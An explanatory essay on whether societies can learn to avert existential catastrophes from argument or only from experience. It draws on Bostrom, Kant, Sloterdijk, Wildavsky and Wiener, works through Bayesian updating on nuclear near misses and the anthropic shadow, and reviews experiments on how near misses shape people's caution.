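# Whether humanity learns about existential risk from experience or from argument

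## What is the difference between learning from experience and learning from argument?

People have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, governments agreed on how many a ship must carry. Learning from experience means changing a belief or a way of acting because a harm has occurred. Learning from argument means changing it because of reasons, such as a calculation, a model, a comparison with the past or an expert's judgement. For most dangers people can do both, and if they ignore the argument, enough of them usually survive the accident to learn from it. An existential catastrophe would not leave enough survivors to do so. Writers on the subject have therefore asked whether humanity can guard against such a disaster on the basis of argument alone, and what else, short of the disaster itself, might move people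 to act.

### Existential risks, near misses and warnings

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He arrives at this definition by sorting risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He classes the theft of a car as personal and endurable, and genocide as local and terminal. A conventional world war would be global, but humanity could eventually recover from it, so he does not count it as existential. His main example from the twentieth century is all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

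A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, at least partly by chance. The usual example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war.

An analytic warning rests on theory, models or expert judgement, and comes before anyone has seen the harm. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of those involved worried that the explosion might set off a runaway chain reaction in the atmosphere. Their worry came entirely from physics, because nobody had ever observed such a reaction.

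A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the final catastrophe, that could prompt people to prevent it. The phrase is now most familiar from debates about artificial intelligence, but it also fits an older case in biology. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

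### Why trial and error fails

The case for foresight is short enough to set out in steps.

1. Trial and error is a loop: people try something, it goes wrong, they find out why, and they try again with a change.
2. The loop needs people who are still there after the error and still able to make the change.
3. An existential catastrophe leaves nobody, or leaves survivors who can never regain what they lost.
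4. Nobody can therefore use one existential catastrophe to prevent the next.
5. Any protection has to be in place before the first one, and only foresight can supply it.

Survivors of a permanent collapse of civilization might know exactly which mistake caused it, but the knowledge would not help them. Bostrom concludes that waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage is unworkable. He calls for the foresight to anticipate new types of threat and the willingness to take preventive action and accept the moral and economic sacrifices it requires.

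Another reason for Bostrom's pessimism about existing habits is that human attitudes to risk grew out of long experience with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, earthquakes and wars, which recurred and always left most of humanity alive. Apart from comet and asteroid strikes, he thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, and certainly none that people could have done anything about. James Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* restates the difficulty using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's distinction between solving a particular problem by trial and error and "learning to learn". Learning to learn means forming habits that work for a whole class of problems, which spares the learner many harmful errors. Humanity would need such habits for existential risks without having made the errors that normally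 produce them.

An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) disputes the premises. It argues that humans are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would kill everyone, but are able to recover from their errors of design or judgement. If that were so, the situation in step 3 would never arise, and trial and error would be enough. But rejecting step 3 on these grounds takes a good deal of confidence, because Bostrom defines risk by the best estimate available at the time, so a danger counts as existential as long as people cannot rule the outcome out. He therefore counts the ignition of the atmosphere, although it later turned out to be physically impossible.

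That example also shows a weakness in learning from argument. The fear was mistaken, but no accident could have corrected it. Whether it was safe to explode the bomb was the question, so the physics had to be right beforehand. People who rely on experience have their mistakes corrected roughly and late, but those who rely on argument may never have them corrected.

### Kant's wars and Sloterdijk's question

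Long before nuclear weapons, Kant asked in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) how states could come to live under common laws. In his seventh proposition, he argued that war, the endless buildup of arms and hardship even in peacetime drive states to attempt some form of order, inadequately at first. Only after devastation, revolution and complete exhaustion do they arrive at what "reason could have told them at the beginning and with far less sad experience", which is that they should leave their lawless condition and form a league of nations. On Kant's account, argument and experience lead to the same conclusion, but learning it from experience involves far more suffering.

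Kant's scheme needs a great deal of time. In his second proposition he writes that reason does not work by instinct but requires trial, practice and instruction. Because one life is too short for this, he argues, each generation must pass on its enlightenment to the next, perhaps through an immense series of generations. An existential catastrophe would cut this series short. Kant partly saw the danger, since he raises the possibility that discord might end by annihilating civilization and all cultural progress, but he answers it with the belief that nature has a purpose. A reader who does not share that belief has no assurance that exhaustion will come before annihilation, although this was a fairly safe guess given the weapons of the eighteenth century.

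Two centuries after Kant, the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk doubted that people learn even from catastrophe. In *Eurotaoismus* (1989), published three years after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, he titled a chapter "Panic culture, or: How much catastrophe do people need?" An anthology from the German psychology magazine *Psychologie heute* had already used the same question as its title, *Wieviel Katastrophe braucht der Mensch?* (1987).

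Guillaume Grandazzi's *Commemorating the Chernobyl disaster* (2006) quotes Sloterdijk's argument against the hope that disasters educate people. That hope assumes that a worse disaster teaches a bigger lesson, and Sloterdijk saw no such link. "In the end, consciousness is tougher than facts," he wrote, and those who would not take advice while it could still help will not learn from experience either. Anyone who still holds this hope after a disaster has changed nothing must conclude that it was not bad enough and that something worse has to happen. Sloterdijk asked how far this could go. With existential risk, a disaster large enough to convince everybody might leave no survivors. Grandazzi also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 thought that people would ban dangerous technologies only after disasters had completely disillusioned them, and who noted that the recent wars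 had not been enough.

None of these claims rests on measurement. In *Deep Time Ecstasy*, a largely sympathetic review of the book's English translation, Andersson (2022) repeats the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's complaint that Sloterdijk's account of modernity lacks empirical grounding. But Sloterdijk and Kant disagree about a matter of fact. Kant expected that suffering would eventually persuade people who ignore reasons, while Sloterdijk expected them to ignore suffering too. The record of disasters and close calls is evidence about which of them was closer to the truth.

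### Wildavsky's case for error and Wiener's case for precaution

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended trial and error as the main source of safety. *Risk and Culture* (1982), which he wrote with the anthropologist Mary Douglas, argues that societies become safer over time by making mistakes and correcting them. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors go uncorrected. A society that has coped with many kinds of trouble should also handle the unexpected better than one that has lived under narrow controls.

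In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that people know how a thing will turn out before they try it. Taken literally, the demand forbids everything. A milder version does harm that is harder to see, because it makes new things more expensive to try. People then try fewer of them, and old hazards that an innovation would have reduced go on hurting people. For example, when regulators hold back a medicine, they prevent its side effects, but people keep dying of the disease it would have treated.

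In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) examines cases where this reasoning fails. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which the users of a shared resource each have an incentive to take too much and together ruin it. Wiener points out that societies can overcome that tragedy if they learn through experience to act together. A fishing village, for instance, sees its catch shrink from year to year and can agree on limits while there are fish left, but a rare global catastrophe gives people no such series of bad years to learn from.

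Wiener gives several reasons why people neglect catastrophes of this kind. One is what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger by how readily examples come to mind, and these catastrophes have no examples. Another is mass numbing, which means that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. A third is underdeterrence, which means that legal penalties deter too weakly when the harm is so vast that the culprit could never pay for it or no court would survive to judge it.

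Wiener's main claim is that, for rare catastrophic risks, the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than the one advocates usually give, uncertainty about how great the danger is. When a danger is uncertain but recoverable, regulators can make a provisional rule and revise it as results come in. They cannot do this if the first bad result would be final, even when scientists understand the danger rather well. In a later essay, *Risk Regulation and Future Learning*, Wiener (2017) follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in noting that a risk of irreversible harm may justify acting first and studying afterwards.

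Wildavsky and Wiener disagree less than their slogans suggest. The learning Wildavsky describes requires repeated trials and survivable errors, and Wiener is writing about dangers that allow neither. Wiener also accepts part of Wildavsky's complaint about precaution, warning that it can follow the wrong priorities and create new risks, some of them also catastrophic. Bostrom's remarks on genetics illustrate this trade-off. The advances that might let a terrorist make a doomsday virus will also lead to better cures and vaccines, so banning the research would deprive people of some of their defences.

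It is harder to agree on which technologies belong in which class, because nobody knows for certain beforehand whether an error with a new technology would be recoverable. A government that treats too many inventions as if an error might be unrecoverable will get the stagnation Wildavsky feared, but if it treats too few that way, it may make a single mistake that leaves no chance to correct the classification. Trial and error cannot safely settle which class a technology belongs in, so even a follower of Wildavsky has to rely on argument to decide.

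Wiener also predicts that the public will tend to worry more than experts about dangers people have experienced vividly, and less than experts about rare catastrophes that nobody has lived through. This follows from the unavailability heuristic, since laypeople rely on memorable events, while specialists also have models and long records. For example, we would expect the public to fear plane crashes more than aviation engineers do, and asteroid strikes less than astronomers do. Such a gap would not prove the experts right, because people who already worry about a catastrophe may be the ones who choose to study it, and specialists can trust their models too much.

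### What lies between experience and argument

Bostrom's claim that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors" goes further than his premises allow. They only rule out learning from the existential catastrophe itself. People can still study near misses and smaller disasters of the same general kind, including those in other countries or industries. They can also stage a disaster in a war game or an emergency exercise, or watch one in a film.

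Burton criticizes Bostrom's firm line between terminal catastrophes and lesser ones, and argues that researchers who treat catastrophes as single events that either happen or do not may lose sight of the processes that lead up to them. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, a book on the philosophy of existential risk, similarly objects that Bostrom's definition is too narrow because it leaves out global disasters that people would survive. These criticisms are relevant to learning because survivors can investigate the disasters Bostrom excludes, and people can watch a dangerous process while it is under way, although they cannot watch its last stage and then correct it.

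Evidence of this in-between kind always needs an argument. A health ministry can learn nothing about smallpox from the dead mice in Australia until somebody explains why the smallpox virus should respond as the mouse virus did. After a near miss, people still have to work out how far to raise their estimate of the danger, which is a problem in probability. Vivid events can also mislead. Wiener cautioned in a 2017 essay that reacting hastily to a striking crisis, without careful learning, can lead to unwise rules.

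Good arguments also rely on experience. Some people have feared that particle accelerators might create a tiny black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Bostrom reports the reassuring reply that cosmic rays already collide in nature at far higher energy densities than present machines reach. In effect, this natural experiment has been running for a very long time. He adds that something other than energy density might matter, in which case the natural collisions would be a poor guide to the artificial ones.

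### Belief, attention, policy and lasting practice

Saying that people "learned" from a disaster or a warning can mean that one or more of four things changed. The first is their beliefs about what is likely or dangerous. The second is attention, or how much time the public, the press and officials give the matter. The third is policy, which covers laws, treaties, budgets and official rules. The fourth is lasting practice, which is what organizations still do years later, when the attention has gone.

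Belief and attention need not change together, as the aftermath of Chernobyl shows. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986 with a short preface on the accident. He remarked there that much of what he had fought for by argument while writing now read like a flat description of the present (quoted in Fischer 2012, *Tschernobyl und die ›Katastrophe nach der Katastrophe‹*). The accident had changed belief, or at least what a writer still had to prove. But attention soon shrank, and twenty years after the accident Grandazzi found that the press and the public usually gave Chernobyl a few days, or at best a few weeks, towards the end of each April.

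Fischer, a literary scholar, writes that states went on building nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident and that no political or economic rethinking set in at the time. This is too sweeping, because some of those states changed the type of reactor they built. According to an essay in the European Review of Books, many Eastern European states moved after the accident to the VVER, a safer Soviet design. Engineers had developed it well before 1986, but the Soviet authorities had chosen the type used at Chernobyl because it was cheaper to build. The essay argues that without the accident, the Soviet Union might have gone on installing the unsafe reactors, and a similar catastrophe would have happened somewhere else.

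## How much should a near miss change an estimate of risk?

Suppose a government opens its archives and the public learns of a previously secret false missile alarm. Such alarms are then more frequent than people thought, which makes nuclear war look more likely. But this one ended harmlessly, which makes each alarm look less dangerous. A careful reasoner should take both facts into account, and a simple model can combine them.

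### The rate of incidents and the chance of escalation

Let λ be the expected number of dangerous incidents per year and c the chance that each one escalates into a catastrophe. The annual risk is then roughly λc. (If incidents arrive independently and at a constant rate, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − e^(−λc), which is close to λc when λc is small.) Learning about a near miss should raise someone's estimate of λ, but learning that it ended harmlessly should lower their estimate of c, so their estimate of the risk may go up or down depending on what they believed beforehand.

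A hypothetical analyst believes that false alarms happen once every twenty years, or 0.05 times a year, and that each has a 10% chance of escalating into nuclear war. She estimates the annual risk at 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. She then learns that ten false alarms occurred in the past 40 years and that none escalated.

1. Ten alarms in 40 years make 10/40 = 0.25 a year, five times her earlier figure. For simplicity she drops her old guess altogether, although someone who trusted it more would move only part of the way.
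2. To revise the 10%, she has to say how firmly she believed it. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this, a curve over all the values an unknown probability might have. Beta(a, b) has the average a/(a + b), and one can read a and b as imaginary past cases, a that escalated and b that did not. Her belief was Beta(1, 9), with an average of 1/10. Ten harmless endings turn it into Beta(1, 19), with an average of 1/20, or 5%.
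3. Her new annual risk is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

The rate rose fivefold and the chance of escalation halved, so the risk is two and a half times what it was. A second analyst might argue that survival is not evidence, because nobody would be alive to count an alarm that had ended the world. He would leave the chance of escalation at 10% and get a risk of 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The analyst's confidence in her first estimate matters more than this disagreement. Each row below starts from the same 10% and the same 0.5% annual risk.

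| Belief about escalation before the news | Chance of escalation afterwards | Annual risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 0.9), a loose guess | 0.9% | 0.23% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 5% | 1.25% |
| Beta(10, 90), a firm opinion | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Survival carries no evidence | 10% | 2.5% |

With the loose guess, ten near misses lower her estimate of the risk. Her estimate would also fall, from 2.5% to 1.25%, if she had expected 0.25 alarms a year all along, because she would then learn only that the alarms had ended harmlessly.

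With a Beta(1, 9) prior, her estimate of the annual risk stays below 1/40, or 2.5%, however many alarms she adds, because she also knows that 40 years went by without a war. If the archives held a hundred alarms instead of ten, her estimated rate of alarms would be 2.5 a year, but the chance of each one escalating would drop to 1/110, making the annual risk about 2.3%.

### Is survival evidence of safety?

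Serious research supports the second analyst's position. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. Only survivors can examine the record, so it never includes a catastrophe that left no survivors. They call this unobservable region of history the anthropic shadow.

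Their main example concerns supervolcanoes. In each period there is an even chance of an eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each one. The probability of no eruption is 0.5, and the probability of an eruption that people survive is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Eruptions therefore occurred in only 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, of the periods in a surviving civilization's past, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high. An earlier paper with a similar model, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), mentions a possible real case, the eruption of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative hypothesis left only about a thousand people alive.

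Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had applied the same reasoning to the whole planet in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this may not show that sterilizing cosmic events are very rare. If intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, they will always find a long past without one, even if such events usually sterilize a neighbourhood like ours every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the times at which habitable planets form, rather than the Earth's own survival, to derive an upper limit on the risk.

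Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that any correction is necessary. He thinks the idea of a correction is attractive because of a misleading analogy between a survivor looking for fatal eruptions and someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. The net can't catch small fish, and its holes normally have nothing to do with which fish are in the pond, so someone who catches only large fish learns nothing about small ones. Whether there is a survivor, however, depends heavily on how often fatal eruptions occur.

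Thomas argues for this in steps, from an ordinary coin to the volcano. Someone who tosses a coin many times should come to believe that the chance of heads is close to the observed share. This remains true if a dog sometimes barks at heads but happens to have stayed silent, because the silence gives no further information about the coin once the number of heads is known. The next case replaces heads with eruptions on Earth and barking with extinction, and a Martian keeps the record. She would be alive whatever happened on Earth, so she can treat the eruptions like coin tosses. The last case is a human who knows all the same facts. The two differ only in that he knows he is the human and she knows she is the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimated frequency of eruptions.

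A small calculation shows what happens to the factor of 5.5. Suppose the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived, and the chance of an eruption is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and his co-authors noticed. Together, these favour 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1, exactly as one head in eleven tosses of a coin would. People who worry about the shadow consider only the evidence from the record given survival, and leave out the evidence from survival itself.

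Thomas expects the step from the dog to the Martian to be controversial. The number of people who ever live depends on whether a fatal eruption occurs, and under some theories of how to reason about one's own existence, that number affects the odds. He would rather keep ordinary reasoning about chances and revise those theories to fit it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concludes that the naive estimate is probably fine. Its author admits there is a high chance of having missed something, because many clever people accept the anthropic shadow argument.

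Thomas's volcano example differs from the missile alarms in that he takes the chance of surviving an eruption as known and estimates how often eruptions happen, while the analyst is unsure how often an alarm would escalate. The same principle applies, though. Ten harmless endings in a row have a probability of about 90% if one alarm in a hundred escalates, but only about 0.1% if half of them do. Unless there is a special reason to ignore this evidence, the analyst should count it, which makes 1.25% a better estimate than 2.5%. Even those who accept the shadow should apply it in full only to wars that would have left nobody to look back. If a nuclear war would have killed hundreds of millions and spared the rest, the survivors would have recorded it, so the absence of such a war from our records is ordinary evidence.

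### Near misses in published estimates of nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the best worked-out attempt to include false alarms in such a calculation. It defines an inadvertent war as one that begins when the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

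A more detailed model divides escalation into stages, following the procedure at NORAD, the North American command that watches for missiles. If one type of sensor picks up a possible launch, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are still highly confident that the launch is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to fire. This improves on the simple model, which treats an alarm dismissed within a minute the same as one that reached the president, because both ended harmlessly. An alarm that passes the first two stages and is stopped at the third should raise the estimated chance of an alarm passing each of the first two, and lower only the estimated chance of one passing the third.

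American data for 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year, 999 in total. Six of these reached the second stage. No American alarm is publicly known to have ever reached the third. Barrett and colleagues know of one Russian alarm that did, in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket set off the warning system and Russian leaders considered a response.

The hardest input to estimate is the chance that a leader who receives such a warning would launch. Nobody ever has, so the model first assumes that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the cases in which the leader did not launch. After n such cases, the average is 1/(n + 2). For calm times there is one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one in three. For a crisis there are none, so the average is one in two. These alarming figures mostly reflect how little evidence there is.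 The model also needs the chance of a crisis in any year, which it puts most likely at 2%, or one Cuban Missile Crisis in fifty years.

In the June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published version, the average estimate of the probability of inadvertent war is about 2% a year and the median is 0.9%. The 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with an interval from 0.001% to 5%.

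Barrett and colleagues checked these results against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record rules out an annual risk above about 8% with 95% confidence, but it cannot distinguish 2% from 0.02%. They also compared their median with an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer, who had put the chance that nuclear deterrence fails at about 1% a year. The agreement supports their result less than it appears to, because Hellman's figure covers every route to nuclear war and their model borrows his estimate of how often crises occur.

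The false-alarm data were thirty years old, because NORAD had released no rates after the mid-1980s, and the model assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one. The paper suggests that some inputs may be too high, but it also leaves out many ways a war could start, and it recommends trusting the ranges and trends more than any single number. The model is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to recognize a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

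Other estimates have less support. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras 2021), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, includes several, all of which Scouras doubts because they come from intuition or very simple analysis. Hellman puts the chance of a future crisis like the Cuban one that ends in the use of a nuclear weapon at between 0.2% and 1% a year. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, both lived through the Cuban crisis in the White House, but Kennedy thought the odds of war had been between one in three and even, while Bundy later put the risk of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred. In 2005 the office of US Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and Scouras points out that most of the specialists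 must have been wrong.

### What counts as a close call?

Every such estimate requires a list of incidents, and there is no agreed list. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter of the Johns Hopkins volume, Bennett prefers to include doubtful cases and discard them later. He counts a false alert if it reached senior leaders or raised the readiness of nuclear forces. He also counts coups that disturbed control of the weapons, and even cases where a country sent nuclear-armed ships into a crisis zone, as Britain did in the Falklands War. He counts thirteen contexts in which an accidental or unauthorized launch was possible, although his list has fourteen entries, two of them from the Cuban crisis. That crisis included twelve separate incidents. He adds twelve contexts in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons on purpose.

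So the number of near misses could be one, thirteen or 999, depending on how far an alarm had to go to count. This choice need not affect the estimate of annual risk, provided that λ and c refer to the same kind of event. If every first-stage alarm counts, λ is about 143 a year and c must be tiny. Combining that rate with a 10% chance of escalation would predict about fourteen nuclear wars a year. A writer can easily make a less obvious version of this mistake by treating every close call on a long list as if it were as dangerous as the most frightening one. Incidents that come in clusters also can't be treated as independent trials. Twelve scares in one tense month, for example, all arise from the same leaders, orders and fears.

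Secrecy makes any list of near misses incomplete. According to Bennett, most known cases involve the United States partly because it has declassified the most documents. Much of what is known about Soviet cases comes from American intelligence and from memoirs written after 1991. Very little is known about incidents in France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, some of which have poorer warning systems and less time to decide. Bennett treats the number of known cases as a lower limit. But the hidden incidents also ended without a nuclear war, so learning of them would raise λ but lower c, unless one of them turned out to have come closer to war than the known incidents.

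A sceptic can object that most of these events were not near misses, and that they show the safeguards working as intended. Of the 999 American alarms, 993 stopped at the first check and the other six at the second. The United States has had 36 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and none produced a nuclear explosion.

The objection is sound for the routine alarms, and the falling value of c already accounts for it. It is weaker where the safeguard was a particular person. During the Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer on board talked him out of it. Only one of the three senior officers reportedly objected at first. Bennett asks whether the odds were therefore one in three, or whether that officer usually won such arguments, and nobody knows the answer.

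The successful tests also come mostly from quiet years. Barrett and colleagues cite an account by Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, of how NORAD judged warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In calm times, a false alarm could reach that level only if satellites and radar were both wrong. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough. The hundreds of alarms that officers dismissed in peacetime are therefore weak evidence of how the next one would end in a crisis.

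## What do people actually learn from near misses and disasters?

After a narrow escape, few people do the kind of arithmetic the missile analyst did. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, have run experiments on how people respond instead.

### Near misses that look like successes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment, the first in the paper, in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss that only luck kept from failing. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager who failed quite differently. An organization that judges people this way has little reason to ask what the lucky manager did wrong.

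In the next experiments, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover. They could wait out bad weather or drive on through it, which might wreck the wheels. In one version, everyone saw the same data on failures, and the near-miss group read one extra paragraph. People with near-miss information chose to drive on more often than people without it.

To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley separate calculated risk from felt risk. Calculated risk is the probability people give when asked for a number, which they reach by applying rules. Felt risk is how dangerous the situation seems, which comes from associations, such as the memory that the last few drives went well. The near misses lowered felt risk and made people bolder, but did not necessarily lower the probability they gave. Someone can therefore repeat the official figure correctly and still act as if it were lower.

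Whether this was a mistake depends on how far people should have trusted the figure. Suppose engineers put the chance of wheel failure at 40%, and three earlier drives in the same conditions went well. If the 40% counts as much as a hundred past cases, or Beta(40, 60) in the notation used for the missile alarms, the three good drives lower it only to 40/103, or 39%. If it counts as much as ten cases, they lower it to 4/13, or 31%. A participant who doubted the engineers could therefore defend taking somewhat more risk. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, and it does not fit people who kept the same probability and still took the risk. But people are often bad at putting their beliefs into numbers, so an unchanged number is only weak evidence that their belief stayed the same.

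### Insurance and evacuation

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same effect with hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. When asked about flood insurance, people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. The researchers then asked whether people would evacuate before a hurricane, and varied the stated probability of damage. The near miss still had a strong effect, even though the odds were clearly stated.

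Even specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters chose less insurance after a near miss, and some participants chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release about the hurricane research. This casts some doubt on a claim in *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings. They may do so only with hazards they handle at work, or the habit may be less common among them than the article assumes.

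Evidence from real storms is less discouraging. In July 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Two months later, Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied whether the false alarm had made people ignore the second warning. Dillon reports in *Close encounters* that they found no such effect, and that the evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

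These results can both be right. Participants in an experiment decide alone, from a page of text, and lose nothing if they are wrong. People on a real coast receive official orders and can see whether their neighbours are preparing to leave, which earlier research has found to influence their own precautions. Those who left for Bertha had also already treated the storm as dangerous, whereas the experiments mostly concern people for whom the hazard passed harmlessly. The experiments show that a lucky escape can reduce caution when little else differs, but they can't show how large the effect is when a real storm approaches.

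Dillon now believes that near misses mainly change how bad people expect the consequences to be, through what they remember, and do not change how likely they think the event is. In another hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*) measured participants' general optimism and appetite for risk. A harmless near miss made people more optimistic but did not change their appetite for risk, and the more optimistic people took fewer precautions. However, the experiment varied the near miss and only measured optimism, so feeling safe may have made people more optimistic rather than the other way around.

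### Disasters that almost happened

A near miss can also frighten people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, which they call a resilient near miss, underestimate the next danger and take more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened, a vulnerable near miss, encourages precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise already booked in hurricane season, and operating an offshore oil rig with a storm on the way, and among people with different levels of real expertise.

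In a hypothetical example, one resident hears that her house came through the last hurricane undamaged. Another hears the same about her house, but also that a tree fell across the driveway where her children had been playing an hour earlier. Both were lucky, but the second resident is more likely to board up her windows next time. In the 2015 experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who read about no near miss, and also fewer than people who read about one with conspicuous bad consequences.

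The second resident has also learned that the storm can bring down trees where people stand, and Dillon writes that the vulnerable version "adds information" which counteracts the reassurance. Part of the effect may therefore be a sensible response to evidence rather than to wording. This suggests investigating near misses and publishing what nearly went wrong, since a frightening label without those details may be a much less effective warning.

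People can see a nuclear false alarm as a sign of safety or of vulnerability. One person can say that the Russians recognized the Norwegian rocket as a false alarm in time, and another that they considered a nuclear response to a scientific experiment. The description someone prefers depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-question scale of how readily someone sees near misses as signs of vulnerability, reduced from 21 questions given to 298 people recruited online. Scores on the scale helped predict how people reacted to a new disaster scenario. A government that publicizes a close call should therefore expect it to alarm some citizens and reassure others, even if they all accept the same facts.

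Over time, people can also come to see a near miss less as a disaster that almost happened and more as one that did not. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combined a field study with two laboratory experiments on failed attacks. Concern was high at first and then fell, as it does after successful attacks. People also came to feel that the attempt had been further from succeeding, although the facts of the attempt had not changed.

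With terrorism, however, officials may want people to be less afraid. *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, a project of CREATE, a University of Southern California centre on the economics of terrorism, describes research in which people who read only the news of an attack were more inclined to put off attending a public event. Those who also received a "risk inoculation" message, meant to encourage analytical thinking, were less inclined to stay away. Greater fear after an event therefore doesn't always mean that people have learned better from it.

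Organizations can keep written records of close calls and assign somebody to study them, which individuals usually don't do. Tinsley (2023), in *Lessons learned in blood*, argues that organizations often fail to do so, partly because of bad leadership and partly because of this same psychology, although airlines have had more success.

### Learning the odds by reading or by trying

The near-miss experiments give people both a stated probability and a story about the past. Psychologists who study gambling have separated these two kinds of information. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The average loss from the gamble is 0.10 × 32 = 3.2 points, so the certain loss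 is slightly better.

One group read this description, and 64% of them took the certain loss. The other group saw only two buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that option, and people could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted. Only 28% of this group took the certain loss, and the rest gambled. People gave the rare loss more weight when they read about it than when they had to discover it for themselves, a difference known as the description–experience gap.

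Most people stopped pressing early, typically after about fifteen presses, or seven or eight per button. Seven presses of the risky button can turn out in the following ways.

| Times the loss appears in seven presses | Probability | Apparent chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48% | 0 |
| Once | 37% | 14% |
| Twice or more | 15% | 29% or more |

The chance of loss that people observe averages exactly 10% across everyone, so the samples are not biased. But the most common result by far is to see no loss at all, and to those people the gamble looks safe. They can choose it without being careless or irrational, because they are responding to what they saw.

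*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 participants. The gap was robust, though its size depended on the kind of gamble. Its largest cause was sampling error from small samples. But the gap remained when people had seen outcomes in almost exactly the true proportions, so they also seem to use the same odds somewhat differently depending on how they learned them.

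Outside the laboratory, a long run of good results can hide the risk of a loss large enough to wipe them all out. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, repeats an example from the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb. A trader went six years without a bad quarter and made close to $80 million, then lost $300 million in one catastrophe. His first six years would have made the strategy look excellent.

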